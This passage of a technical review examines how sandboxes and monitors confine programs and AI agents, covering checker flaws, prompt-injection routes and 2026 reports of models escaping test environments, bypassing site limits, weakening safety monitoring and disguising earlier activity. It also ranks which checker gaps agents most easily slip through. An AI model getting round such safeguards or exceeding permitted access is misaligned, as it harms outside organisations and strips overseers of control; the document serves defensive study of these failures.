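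Under Lampson's rule of transitivity, any program that a confined program calls must be either trusted or confined as well. Lampson rejected the simplest rule, which would forbid all calls to other programs, as impractical because even an innocent request to the operating system can carry information. A "call" here means any transfer of control that the confined program causes, so transitivity covers running services as well as child processes. A kernel-enforced policy that descendants inherit satisfies the transitivity rule for the programs an agent starts. A designer has to trust, confine or block access to services that were already running.

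Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three categories:

- **Storage.** The program writes somewhere that an unconfined program can read.
- **Legitimate channels.** The program hides information in an output that it is supposed to produce, such as the bill for its services.
- **Covert channels.** The program signals through something that nobody intended for communication, such as its effect on the speed of the system.

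Lampson thought fairly ordinary techniques could block storage leaks once a designer had identified every kind of storage, but he doubted that any rigorous method could find every channel in even a moderately complex system. The caller would have to determine what the program put into legitimate and covert channels, or accept some leakage and limit its rate.

Legitimate channels can still leak data after a designer has closed most other routes. *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) reports a test of 74 scripted attacks against ZTAC, a system that makes a coding agent send all its requests through a separate process called a broker. ZTAC blocked 58 attacks and held 14 for a person to review. The other two succeeded, each by sending a disguised secret to an address that the policy allowed. ZTAC searches outgoing data for the patterns of known kinds of secret, but these patterns can't cover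 every way of encoding one.

A single process can also pool permissions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) distinguishes complete mediation, under which a monitor checks every request, from secure information flow, which limits where data may go after a program has read it. An agent may have permission to read a private file and, later, to send a message. A monitor that checks each request in isolation can approve both and still allow a leak.

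Information flow is hard to track through a language model because the model mixes everything in its context. Pirch and colleagues found that all four widely used agents they examined put trusted and untrusted data into one shared context. Anything one tool returned could therefore affect how the agent used the next.

### Files that another program acts on later

Lampson observed that an unconfined program might read stored data soon after the confined program wrote it or "at some later time". A similar delay can let an agent's code run outside its sandbox. The agent writes a file where it has permission to write, and the monitor intercepts only this permitted write. Later, a trusted program outside the sandbox finds the file and treats it as instructions, which it carries out with the developer's full permissions.

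Eight of Commey's attacks were of this kind. All eight succeeded against one of the compared systems, which combined an allowlist with a sandbox modeled on those that current coding agents place around commands. The sandbox still kept every write inside the workspace, as intended. To check whether an attack had succeeded, the test system usually ran an ordinary tool on the files afterward, as a developer would. In the cases that needed an interactive editor, it checked only that the file the editor would read contained the attack. ZTAC blocked three of the attacks and held the other five for review.

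Commey attributes these failures to approving a name when the effect depends on the object the name later refers to. The path of a file inside the workspace may look harmless, but another tool may recognize the file by its location or contents and run it. ZTAC therefore has rules for kinds of files that other tools execute or take instructions from, and most of these rules require a person to approve a write. The default set has 26 rules, and ZTAC allows access to any path that matches none of them. The rules form a denylist for these writes, so a new tool that acts on an unlisted kind of file would reopen the gap.

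NVIDIA's team recommends blocking agents from changing the configuration files that control them and their extensions, even with the user's approval, because the code these files start often runs outside the sandbox. The user would have to edit the files by hand. The team also recommends putting the whole development environment in the sandbox, along with everything it starts. A trusted program that uses a file would then run under the same limits as the agent that wrote it.

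L3M checks the file at the time of use. A person approves the exact contents of a project's build files, and the harness stores a digest of them where no agent session can write. Any later edit cancels the approval. The harness doesn't have to predict which writes are dangerous, but the protection covers only tools that check the approval before acting on a file.

Tighter control over files also interrupts legitimate work. With ZTAC in place, the test system completed 43 of 46 single operations but only 4 of 7 longer workflows. The single operations required 8 approvals from a simulated reviewer that always approved.

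### When the monitor keeps its own records

A monitor can also misinterpret a request that it intercepts. If it uses the program's earlier requests to keep its own record of context, such as which connection a descriptor refers to, that record can stop matching the kernel's.

This is how the Janus team made the networking error that experienced reviewers missed for years. A Janus policy might allow a program to use port 80 with TCP, the protocol for reliable connections, but not with UDP, a simpler protocol. Whenever the program created a socket, Janus recorded the socket's protocol under its descriptor number. When the program later asked to use that descriptor number on port 80, Janus checked the recorded protocol.

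Unix programs can also make an existing descriptor number refer to a different socket by duplicating another descriptor onto it. The Janus team hadn't taken this into account. After such a change, Janus could still have the number recorded as a TCP socket when it now referred to a UDP socket, and would approve a request that broke the policy. This error can occur without a second thread or precise timing, so removing races wouldn't have fixed it.

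The team changed Janus to query the kernel for a socket's protocol when it needed to decide, using an existing interface they had overlooked. They could have made Janus track every system call that duplicates a descriptor, but Unix has several, and future versions might add more. Garfinkel concludes that a monitor should avoid copying the operating system's state, and that policies should depend on as little state as possible. Querying the kernel gives Janus the correct protocol but does not remove the race over shared descriptors.

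Knowing about this class of error seems to be only a partial defense. ZTAC is meant to prevent mismatches between names and objects, yet Commey found eight flaws in it while writing the attacks and reviewing the code, and seven were such mismatches. Each was in a check that the design had treated as internal. Commey fixed all eight flaws and added tests for them.

ZTAC also has two copies of its policy, one in the broker and one in the sandbox rules for the programs it starts. If the copies disagreed, a program might be able to do something that the broker would have refused. ZTAC generates both from the same source, and Commey tested them on 52 cases. All the results matched what Commey had specified in advance, including three where the sandbox or the broker was deliberately stricter. Testing can't cover every case, but using one source means that nobody has to keep two sets of rules in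 agreement by hand.

### Resolving paths outside the kernel

Monitors can make a similar mistake with file paths. A monitor has to know which file a path refers to before it can apply a rule, and many paths can lead to the same file, so it tries to reduce each path to a single standard form. The mistake is to treat this as simple text processing that starts from the working directory and goes up one level at each `..`.

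The kernel can resolve the same path differently for different processes. An absolute path starts at the process's root directory, which on Unix can differ from the monitor's and even between two processes of the same application. On Linux, /proc/self refers to whichever process accesses it, so the monitor and the program can follow the same path and reach different places. If the last part of a path is a symbolic link, the monitor also has to determine whether to follow it. Janus first resolved paths in user space and got some of these cases wrong. Even an exact copy of the kernel's rules could become wrong when the kernel changed.

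The Janus team then moved path resolution into their kernel module. When the module copied a path from the program's memory, it called the kernel's own function for resolving paths on behalf of the requesting process. Janus then got the kernel's answer, which took that process's directories into account, and the policy program became several hundred lines shorter. This fixed the misreading, but someone could still change a link after the check.

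Corbet (2019), in *Restricting path name lookup with openat2()*, calls path lookup "one of the more complex things the kernel does". It is even harder for a user-space program when a hostile user controls the path. Linux developers had been trying to make the standard file-opening calls safer since at least 2014. Linux 5.6 added `openat2()`, which can keep a whole lookup beneath a chosen directory and can also forbid all symbolic links (Linux manual, *openat2(2)*). The kernel enforces these limits as it follows the path, and it returns an error if it can't be sure that a step up to a parent directory stayed inside the chosen one.

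The manual also records that FreeBSD's earlier version of this idea had a bug that made it "effectively insecure", so moving path resolution into the kernel doesn't guarantee that it is correct. But the decision and the access then use the same lookup, and developers have one implementation to repair. The new call is most useful to a program that opens files itself, such as a broker working for an agent, and much less useful to a monitor that lets another process repeat the lookup.

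### Programs that carry on after a refusal

A sandbox can make a system less secure by refusing a request. Many services start with full administrative privileges, do the few things that require them, and then make a system call to give them up. If the sandbox refuses that call, a program that checks for the error will stop, but one that doesn't will keep running with full privileges and be more dangerous than it would have been without the sandbox.

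Garfinkel found this flaw in several common FreeBSD services after a casual look at their code. Programs also ignored failures of other calls that would have restricted them, such as those that limit resource use. The paper therefore recommends allowing a program to reduce its own privileges. If the policy must refuse such a call, the safest response is to stop the program.

The mistake still occurs in widely used software. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-35535* (2026) describes a high-priority flaw in sudo, which drops privileges before running a program that sends mail. Affected versions did not treat a failure to drop them as a fatal error, so a local user might have been able to gain administrative privileges. Such calls almost never fail in ordinary use, so developers rarely see what their program does after a failure, but an interposer can make these failures common.

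A refusal can also stop more than the action the policy forbids. Roy counted 64 refused tool calls in seven weeks of ordinary research with a coding agent. In 54 of them, the agent had chained several commands and only one contained something a rule prohibited, but the harness refused the whole chain. This slows the agent down, but it is probably safer than skipping only the forbidden command, since later commands may depend on earlier ones.

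### Private copies instead of refusals

Where possible, Garfinkel recommends giving the program its own copy of a sensitive resource instead of refusing access, a method the paper calls virtualization. A program often needs to change a file or setting only for its own use. With a private copy, it can make the change and work normally without affecting anyone else's version.

One way to do this is to redirect the program's requests to a copy of the file. Another is to use the operating system to give the program a separate file tree. A replacement library can also imitate the result of a privileged operation. The tool fakeroot does this for people who package software, so that a program can behave as though it had administrative privileges. A program gains nothing by bypassing fakeroot, as with Garfinkel's library for safe file access.

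Lampson had suggested making a private copy of a file in 1973 to stop an information leak. Some systems prevent anyone from writing to a file while another program is reading it. A confined program can use this to send a signal, since the file's owner can tell from a blocked write that the program has the file open. Lampson proposed copying the file as soon as someone tried to write to it. The confined program would continue reading the copy, and the writer would proceed without learning that the file was in use.

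Private copies are now common where people run untrusted code. *CodeAlchemy* (2026) describes a system that runs many programs and records how they behave. Its sandbox lets the programs read files on the host machine but redirects their writes to temporary memory. The survey *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that run each task in a cloud sandbox with its own snapshot of the file system, so that one task can't contaminate another.

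A private copy protects the original from changes, but the program can still read the contents, so the CodeAlchemy sandbox also blocks access to sensitive directories. Copies can't undo effects outside the machine, such as a message that has already reached another server. They work best when people can throw the files away afterwards, as they can after most test runs. But a developer who asks an agent to change a program wants to keep the result, and once the changed files are back in the real project, trusted programs outside the sandbox may act on them.

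## What is known about agents working around restrictions

A gap in a checker matters only if the contained program finds and uses it. Watson, like Chen and Lin, assumed an adversary who was looking for one. For AI agents, much of the public evidence comes from disclosures in 2026 by OpenAI and by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. These are incident reports and follow-up experiments rather than studies of interposition, and the companies that wrote them also built the models.

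### Seven runs in a very large archive

Most of the disclosures concern cybersecurity evaluations. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a model receives a fictional scenario and must retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag, by breaking into a machine on a test network. Developers run these exercises without the filters that normally block such activity, to measure what the model can do.

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026), published on July 30, describes three incidents in which a model gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems. The incidents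 involved six runs, four of them against the same organization. All took place in or around test environments from Irregular, an outside company. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left a connection open. Anthropic had reached two of the affected organizations by then, and neither had noticed the intrusion, so such events can easily stay unknown unless the developer looks for them.

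The July search missed a set of transcripts. In a September 9 assessment, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, which brought the total to seven runs. It also widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including records of training and of non-security evaluations. An automated first stage picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and a Claude model reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

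A meaningful rate would divide the seven runs by the number of runs in which the model had got stuck and a route to the outside was open, rather than by all 481 million. Anthropic does not report how many such runs there were. The search also started from signs of internet access, so it was poorly suited to finding an agent that worked around a restriction without going online.

The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, covers a smaller and more informative sample of 122 runs, in which seven models attempted the same cybersecurity challenge. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations. Nine of these were among the 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5, a count that Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. The other was among the 35 runs of OpenAI's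 GPT-5.6 Sol, and the remaining 44 runs had none. The 21% rate for Mythos 5 is high, but it applies to one difficult challenge with open internet access and the developers' filters switched off. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the intended scope.

### Broken, misconfigured and unenforced limits

These events involved different kinds of limit, and not all of them were escapes. OpenAI's July incident is the clear case of a broken boundary, because the isolation was in place and the models defeated it by exploiting a flaw in the software.

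Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the August 31 follow-up on security, describes an automated review of transcripts from recent internal evaluations of unreleased models. In evaluations run inside Anthropic's sandbox tooling, the review found no example of a model breaking the sandbox's boundary to reach outside resources. It did find "various sandboxing misconfigurations that models made use of", though none led to a compromise of systems outside the sandbox.

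This is encouraging, but the result covers only recent internal evaluations and depends on the monitors recognizing an escape, and Anthropic does not say how many transcripts it reviewed. Anderson's remark about tiger teams applies here, since a boundary that nobody has broken may still be breakable. Anthropic was moving its riskiest cybersecurity sandboxes to stronger isolation and directing unreleased models to search for weaknesses.

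All four of Anthropic's incidents involved a misconfigured boundary. The operators believed a barrier existed when none did, so the models did not have to break through one. Anthropic concedes that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", which was the configuration of the environment. Such an error may go unnoticed for months when programs use only the routes their operators intended, but an agent that has run out of those routes is much more likely to find it.

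A rule can also be stated without being enforced. The prompts in Anthropic's incidents did not even state a rule about the internet. They said "you have no internet access", which is a claim about the environment. A model that finds a working connection has evidence that the claim is false and no instruction to stay off the network. Anthropic now asks outside testers to phrase boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", and to state which targets and actions are in scope. AISI had not instructed its agents against using the internet in this way or against deceiving people. It had previously seen no clear need for such instructions with models trained to behave well.

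The cases closest to failures of interposition appear in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9. In these cases, Claude worked around a restriction on data or a limit in its tool for fetching web pages. A limit in a tool checks only one route, and Claude obtained the result by another. Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal and considers the behavior significantly less severe than the earlier incidents. It withholds details to protect the organizations involved. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company has cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

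At least one such case arose outside any test. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Bypassed Georgia Paywall, Anthropic Confirms* (2026), which relays reporting by Axios and the Guardian, says that Claude obtained public vote totals that the state of Georgia normally charges for while working on an internal statistics project. An Anthropic spokesperson said that nobody had asked the model to do this. The harm was slight, but the case is important because the task had nothing to do with hacking. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that on October 20 OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

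### How well a stated rule holds

Anthropic's September assessment includes experiments on the effect of wording alone. The researchers cut off a transcript from one of the incidents at a chosen point and edited what the model had just read. They then generated many continuations with and without the edit to compare how often the model carried on.

In one experiment, Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Without a reminder, Mythos 5 never stopped. It stopped in 90% of continuations when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 55% when one turn of its own activity followed the reminder, and in 40% when three turns did. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model's own recent actions outweigh the instruction.

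The continuations started from points where the model was already close to a harmful action, so a rule at the start of a task might work better. But the original runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours and the experiment covered only three turns, so it gives little reason to expect that a rule in the opening prompt will still have much effect hundreds of actions later.

Opus 4.7, an older model, responded to different cues. It had recognized that its target was a real company but treated the company as part of the exercise. Adding more evidence that the company was real hardly changed its behavior. Adding a notice from the target system that access was not permitted reduced the share of continuations in which the model took any action against that system from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining actions only read data. A firm note from the operator reduced the share to zero.

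Some of the persistence came from harnesses that gave the model no way to stop. In the January incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 made its target unreachable and tried to abort the task. The abort command failed because of an error in Anthropic's harness, and the model tried seven more times during the run. In another incident, an internal research model looked for other targets after the test environment shut down its assigned one. The researchers replayed that run with an added instruction allowing the model to end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. It then gave up within four turns every time. When they replayed the run from a later point, after the model had begun to examine whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in only 40% of cases.

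For the assessment, the researchers also ran three of the incidents through Claude Code's auto-mode classifier, a model that reviews an agent's actions. The classifier would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions, 55% of those in Opus 4.7's attack and only 7% of the research model's. After a denial, Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real target, and the research model rarely continued. Mythos 5 often tried a slightly different version of the action, which the classifier also blocked. Anthropic ran only a limited number of these continuations and does not know how often a changed request would eventually succeed. Even in this small sample, models responded differently to a refusal, so an operator can't assume that an agent will stop or that it will try a variation.

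Auto mode brings in the user after three denials in a row, even if the denied requests differ. Janus's limit on repeated calls applies only to identical requests.

The same replays support auto mode's practice of hiding the agent's explanations from the classifier. A different monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, because that reasoning described the environment as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half.

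### Repeat runs by model

Seven runs are too few to compare models, so Anthropic built simulated scenarios and ran them repeatedly. A language model acting as an auditor simulated the environment and tried to elicit bad behavior.

One scenario was a capture-the-flag task whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. The researchers counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system, and based the reported rates on 150 runs. Another scenario used ordinary software, data and operations work that the model could not complete without probing or breaking a simulated sandbox boundary, and the researchers counted concrete attempts to cross that boundary.

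| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action (capture the flag) | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox (coding work) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst of its production models in both scenarios. Its figures support this for the capture-the-flag task, but Sonnet 4.6 had a higher rate in the sandbox scenario. This makes Mythos 5 look less like an exception. Several older models tried to leave the sandbox in about half of the runs or more, during work unrelated to security.

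The newer models did much better in the sandbox scenario. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave the sandbox, but it took a severely harmful action in a third of its capture-the-flag runs, so a good result on one kind of boundary is weak evidence of how a model will treat another.

These percentages don't estimate how often an agent misbehaves in normal use, because the tasks were impossible by design and Anthropic doesn't know how often similar conditions arise in deployment. The environments were also simulations. In every capture-the-flag run with severe harm, the model had correctly stated that something about the situation was fake. Some models may have been better at noticing the simulation, or quicker to treat it as permission to misbehave.

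### Faulty tests or faulty models?

In July, Anthropic judged its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". On this reading, the models did what a capture-the-flag exercise requires. They had false information about their network, no limits on where to search, and in one case a fictional target with nearly the same name as a real company. Anthropic found no sign that they pursued their own goals, coordinated with other agents or hid what they had done. Press coverage of the September assessment often kept to this account. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, for example, says the cause "was not a model deciding to break out".

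By then, Anthropic had changed its mind about part of this. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they said they believed. It now identified two alignment failures: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify its actions, and recklessness, in which it keeps trying to complete the task even when this could cause harm.

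The main evidence for biased reasoning comes from a test in which the researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from its run, without the surrounding context, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be real, but during the run the model had clearly recognized evidence of a real system in only 1% of its actions. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the copies had to answer a direct question, while the model had ignored the issue in 27% of its actions. But in the other 72%, it had described the output as part of a simulation, which inattention cannot explain.

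Recklessness has stronger support, since showing it doesn't require determining what a model believed. Just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, the researchers added evidence that the internet was real. The share of continuations in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that it was on the public internet stopped it from carrying out the plan, and in 22% of those continuations it then looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

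Researchers outside Anthropic reached similar conclusions. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reconstructed AISI's evaluation as a simulation. Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other developers, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5. In AISI's original incident, an agent did try to make its earlier activity look harmless after a person challenged it, which also weakens one part of the more favorable reading.

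If the behavior comes from training, better test environments will not remove it. Anthropic suspects that models learn to push past obstacles from flawed training tasks that allow cheating or can't be completed without it. To test this, it trained a version of Opus 4.8 on tasks that were open to cheating and put it in a simplified simulation of OpenAI's July incident. That version carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while the eight production models never did. Anthropic had also left some tasks that reward a model for accepting failure out of Mythos 5's training, which it now calls a mistake. In a later experiment, adding more such tasks reduced biased reasoning. The training experiments suggest that developers can both cause and reduce the behavior, but Anthropic found no definite root cause.

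The two readings are largely compatible. The faulty setups explain how the models could reach real systems, and Anthropic still thinks that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. But the setups do not explain why Mythos 5 carried on as the evidence accumulated, or why models tried to leave a sandbox during simulated coding work. How far the behavior extends beyond such conditions is still disputed. Anthropic considers the severe forms unlikely in ordinary use, but the October cases make it hard to say the same of the milder habit of going around an obstacle.

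The incidents don't show how common either form is, partly because cybersecurity evaluations select for this behavior. Anthropic notes that these evaluations favor persistence and creativity in working around obstacles, and that testers run them many thousands of times. A model that gives up at the first barrier scores low, and even rare behavior will eventually appear across that many runs.

The developers also decide which transcripts to search, what counts as an incident and which details to publish. Anthropic's account is more credible because its September revision was unflattering to the company, but language models graded most of the outputs behind its figures, and its staff could not check them all by hand. Anthropic has given METR, an independent evaluation organization, access to transcripts and employees for a separate investigation. AISI (2026) found that alignment failures had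 contributed to its own incident, but it still holds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

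## Which failures matter when the program can search

A gap in a checker does damage only when the program reaches it. Programs differ greatly in what they do after a request fails, so the same gap can be harmless with one program and serious with another.

### Four programs behind the same checker

An ordinary buggy program does what its programmers wrote. When a request fails, it can stop, repeat the request or use a fallback its programmers supplied. Its behavior changes little over time, so if it hasn't hit a gap in the interposition layer after long use, it probably won't.

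A program that carries a fixed attack can try only the route its author chose, however well the author knows the checker. If that route is closed, the program fails every time until the author writes a new version.

Malicious input can also influence an agent. NVIDIA's team says attackers can plant instructions in places such as code repositories, pull requests, version histories and replies from tool servers. The planted text supplies a goal and the model works out how to achieve it, so the attacker doesn't need to know the machine in advance.

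An agent that meets a refusal during a legitimate task has the same abilities as one trying to escape, but it is looking for a way to finish the task. It crosses the boundary only if the method it finds happens to lie outside it. Anthropic calls this overeager behavior and observes that it "looks like reasonable problem-solving" but goes beyond what the user authorized.

| Contained program | Knows alternatives? | Can write code? | Can retry? | Learns from error messages? |
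|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary buggy program | Only the fallbacks its programmers wrote | Rarely | Yes, usually with the same request | No, beyond the errors its programmers expected |
| Program with a fixed attack | Only those its author included | Only as its author planned | Yes, within the author's plan | No, though its author may learn between versions |
| Agent steered by malicious input | Yes, from the model's training and from the attacker | Yes | Yes, with changed requests | Yes |
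| Agent refused during a legitimate task | Yes, from the model's training | Yes | Yes, with changed requests | Yes |

The two agents have nearly identical abilities. Intent affects what an agent looks for and whether it is willing to stop, but not what it can find. Pirch and colleagues therefore treat the model as an untrusted user in their comparison with operating systems, even when nobody is attacking it.

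### What an agent does after a refusal

Many agents treat a blocked operation as a problem to solve. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 combinations of model and harness on 89 terminal tasks, with and without restrictions on network access, file writes and administrative privileges. Linux enforced the restrictions on every process an agent started. Nobody told the agents about the restrictions, so they learned of one only when an operation failed.

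Under the strictest policy, a third of the trials (675 of 2,051) hit at least one block, and trials that hit a network block averaged 10.5 denials. On the 82 tasks that remained solvable, the share of runs in which agents quit early rose only from 2.4% to 2.7%, while success fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. Most of the additional failures were runs that timed out or finished with a wrong answer. Davidovich and colleagues also read 200 restricted runs of two tasks and attributed the overhead almost entirely to agents building what they needed by other means. They did not test whether the restrictions were secure.

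These agents had little information about whether a policy or a fault had stopped them. *From Denial to Detour* (Lian, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) tested how much that matters. In each of its 43 scenarios, an agent's first tool call failed and a second tool could produce the same effect. The failure message reported a policy denial, a technical fault or no reason. Switching to the second tool was the right response to a fault, but it broke the policy after a denial.

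All nine models in the study distinguished denials from faults to some extent, switching tools in 3% to 30% of runs after a denial and in 17% to 67% after a fault. When the message gave no reason, each model's switching rate was within nine percentage points of its rate after a fault. An unexplained refusal therefore encourages the program to look for another route. If the restriction covers every route, the search only wastes time, but it could find a way around a checker with gaps, so such a checker should explain its refusals.

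Tool developers often write error messages that suggest what to try next, which helps an agent recover from a broken tool. Adding one sentence with such a suggestion to the denial changed the results greatly, and seven of the nine models went on to produce the forbidden effect in 46% to 100% of runs. Across all nine models, the rate was similar for high-risk actions (62%) and medium-risk ones (60%). The models were inexpensive, and three ran with reasoning switched off, so the strongest agents may behave differently.

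### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each attempt independently has a chance *p* of encountering a gap, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts encounters one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 1%, this chance is about 10% for 10 attempts, 63% for 100, and 95% for 300. It first exceeds 50% at the 69th attempt.

The 1% is only an illustration, but the calculation shows why a checker that stops 99 attempts in 100 can still fail against a program that keeps varying its requests. Repeating the same request does not improve the program's chances, because *n* in effect stays at 1. Agents do some of both. In tests of *LEANGUARD* (2026), a set of formally verified guardrails for agents, one small model made 271 blocked calls that covered only 141 distinct actions.

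Real attempts are not independent, so assuming that they are can overestimate or underestimate an agent's chance of success. Ten variations on a command may all fail for the same reason, in which case they count for little more than one. But an error message can also improve the next attempt, which Chen and Lin relied on when they returned failed commands to a model for revision. Attempts also accumulate across sessions, so an organization that runs thousands of agents can't judge its exposure by what a single agent does in an afternoon.

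If a route is closed, *p* is zero and the formula gives zero for every *n*, however many attempts an agent makes. An operator who isn't sure whether a gap exists can include that doubt in the calculation. If there is a 10% chance that the boundary has a gap of the kind described, and each attempt would have a 1% chance of success if it does, 300 attempts bring the overall risk to about 9.5%. More attempts can't raise it above 10%, because repetition only finds gaps that already exist.

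In a test by Lian and colleagues with real agent software, one version of the policy covered every tool that could produce the forbidden effect. Agents still tried to produce it in at least half of the 60 runs, and none succeeded. This result holds only while the policy covers every such tool.

### Ranking the failures

Two questions help a defender decide which gaps to fix first. One is whether an agent could come across the gap through ordinary problem-solving, without intending to evade anything. The other is whether closing one instance of the gap closes the whole class. No experiment has compared the four classes of failure on these questions, so the ranking below is based on reasoning about how each class works.

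| Failure class | Can ordinary problem-solving meet the gap? | Does closing one instance close the class? | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps in rules about names and text | Yes, by choosing another common program | No, because other programs have the same effect | First |
| Indirect execution | Yes, by building or testing software | No, because other permitted programs also run code or act for the agent | First |
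| Weaknesses of in-process interposers | Sometimes, when a program starts without the interposer | Partly: repairs can fix known faults, but the program still shares the interposer's memory | Second |
| Races between check and use | Rarely, because something must change at the right moment | Partly: a shared protected copy fixes changes to values, but not to links | Last |

Naming gaps belong at the top because an agent can pass through one without knowing that a rule exists. In Lian and colleagues' test with real software, another version of the policy covered only one of the tools that could produce the forbidden effect. Two of the three models chose a different tool from the start in 21 of their 40 runs, and in those runs they never received a refusal and always produced the forbidden effect. Such narrow rules are common. Lian and colleagues collected 468 rules against shell commands from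 public configuration files for Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, and 437 of them matched the text of a command. Adding the missing commands one at a time is slow, as Chen and Lin's counts showed.

Indirect execution ranks equally high because a coding agent can hardly avoid it while building and testing software. Forbidding one build tool leaves the others available, and forbidding all of them would stop the work. Moving the check from the command to its effect closes a naming gap, but indirect execution can survive that change because a helper with its own permissions may produce the effect outside the checked processes. Indirect execution is therefore harder to repair, although naming gaps are probably easier to find by accident.

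In-process interposers rank next. Ordinary work can disable one, as K23's designers once did by accident, and the program then keeps running, with no calls refused or recorded. That is a reason to rank these weaknesses higher, but relatively few ordinary actions remove an interposer, and overwriting its memory takes either intent or an unlucky bug. Known faults are also easier to fix permanently, as K23 showed, although no such fix gives the interposer memory separate from the program's.

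Races are the failure an agent is least likely to discover by accident. An agent usually issues one command, waits for the result and then decides on the next, so nothing in that cycle changes an argument in the microseconds between check and use. Even if something did, the race would matter only if the policy forbade the new value. Trying again with a different command doesn't make this coincidence much more likely.

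### When races still count

This order applies to accidental failures. An attacker who knows the checker needs only one gap of any kind, and race conditions are among the more dependable. Watson's attacks succeeded every time against all three packages tested.

An agent can bring such an attacker inside the boundary when it downloads packages, runs other people's tests or builds code from unreviewed repositories. Any of that code may contain a fixed attack, which runs at machine speed even though the agent works at the pace of a conversation. The operator of a coding agent therefore has to contain the second program in the comparison as well as the fourth. Good behavior by the model offers little protection, because the model may run the code without detecting the attack.

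Agents also write concurrent programs, in which several threads or processes run at once. Parallel builds and test suites routinely create, rename and replace files while other processes are using them. Such programs can accidentally change something between the check and the use, and may do so many times. If one request in a million went wrong, a million independent requests would give a 63% chance of at least one error. These errors make the checker and its log unreliable, but most would cause a failed operation or a false log entry rather than an escape, because an accidental change rarely involves a forbidden object.

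### Would a well-aligned agent simply stop?

An agent that stops when it is refused makes few attempts, so most of the arithmetic about repeated attempts no longer applies. There is good evidence that many agents do stop. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) tested three coding agents on boundaries in small software projects, with a separate gate that blocked and logged forbidden requests. In all 30 gated runs where a service refused the agent's request, the agent eventually stopped and reported the refusal, though in one run it first tried a forbidden alternative. Across three kinds of boundary, agents tried to cross in 5 of 90 runs, and the gate blocked every attempt.

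All five attempts came from one agent, OpenCode with a DeepSeek model, which sent seven forbidden requests in a single run. Claude Code and Codex CLI made none in 60 runs between them. That is reassuring, but a true rate of almost 5% could produce no attempts in 60 runs, and that rate would matter to an organization with thousands of sessions a day. Dhuri's boundaries were also easy to recognize, because a service refused requests outright or a document marked a route as forbidden.

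The objection is weakest where the checker has a naming gap, because an agent that goes through the gap never receives a refusal. In the 21 runs that went straight through the gap in Lian and colleagues' narrow policy, a disposition to stop when refused could not have stopped the agent.

Users also want agents to be persistent. In the scenarios with a suggested alternative, the two models that mostly respected denials recovered from technical faults in 62% and 43% of runs, compared with 84% to 99% for the other seven. No model had both a low rate of bypassing denials and a high rate of recovery. A better model might achieve both, but developers who train agents to overcome obstacles also have to teach them which obstacles they should not bypass.

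### Do clear refusals help?

Explaining a refusal reduces retries. When *LEANGUARD* told agents why it had blocked a call, the number of blocked calls across all models fell from 983 to 719. The share of denied actions after which agents found a legitimate way forward, such as obtaining a missing confirmation, rose from 5.5% to 9.1%. This improvement is easy and worth making, but in the earlier example, a 27% reduction would turn 100 attempts into 73 and lower the chance of meeting a gap only from 63% to 52%.

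The content of a denial message matters more than its formality. Lian and colleagues tried several remedies on four models, using denials that included a suggested alternative. Without a remedy, the models bypassed 63% of high-risk denials. Labeling the denial more precisely reduced this to 44%, and a system prompt rule against reaching a denied result another way reduced it to 39%. Removing the suggestion reduced it to 18%, with almost no effect on recovery from faults. In the remaining bypasses, the agents found the alternative themselves.

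Of the 403 distinct denial messages that Lian and colleagues found in public Gemini CLI policy files, at least 62 suggested another way to continue. Most of these suggestions were harmless, but some accompanied rules meant for security.

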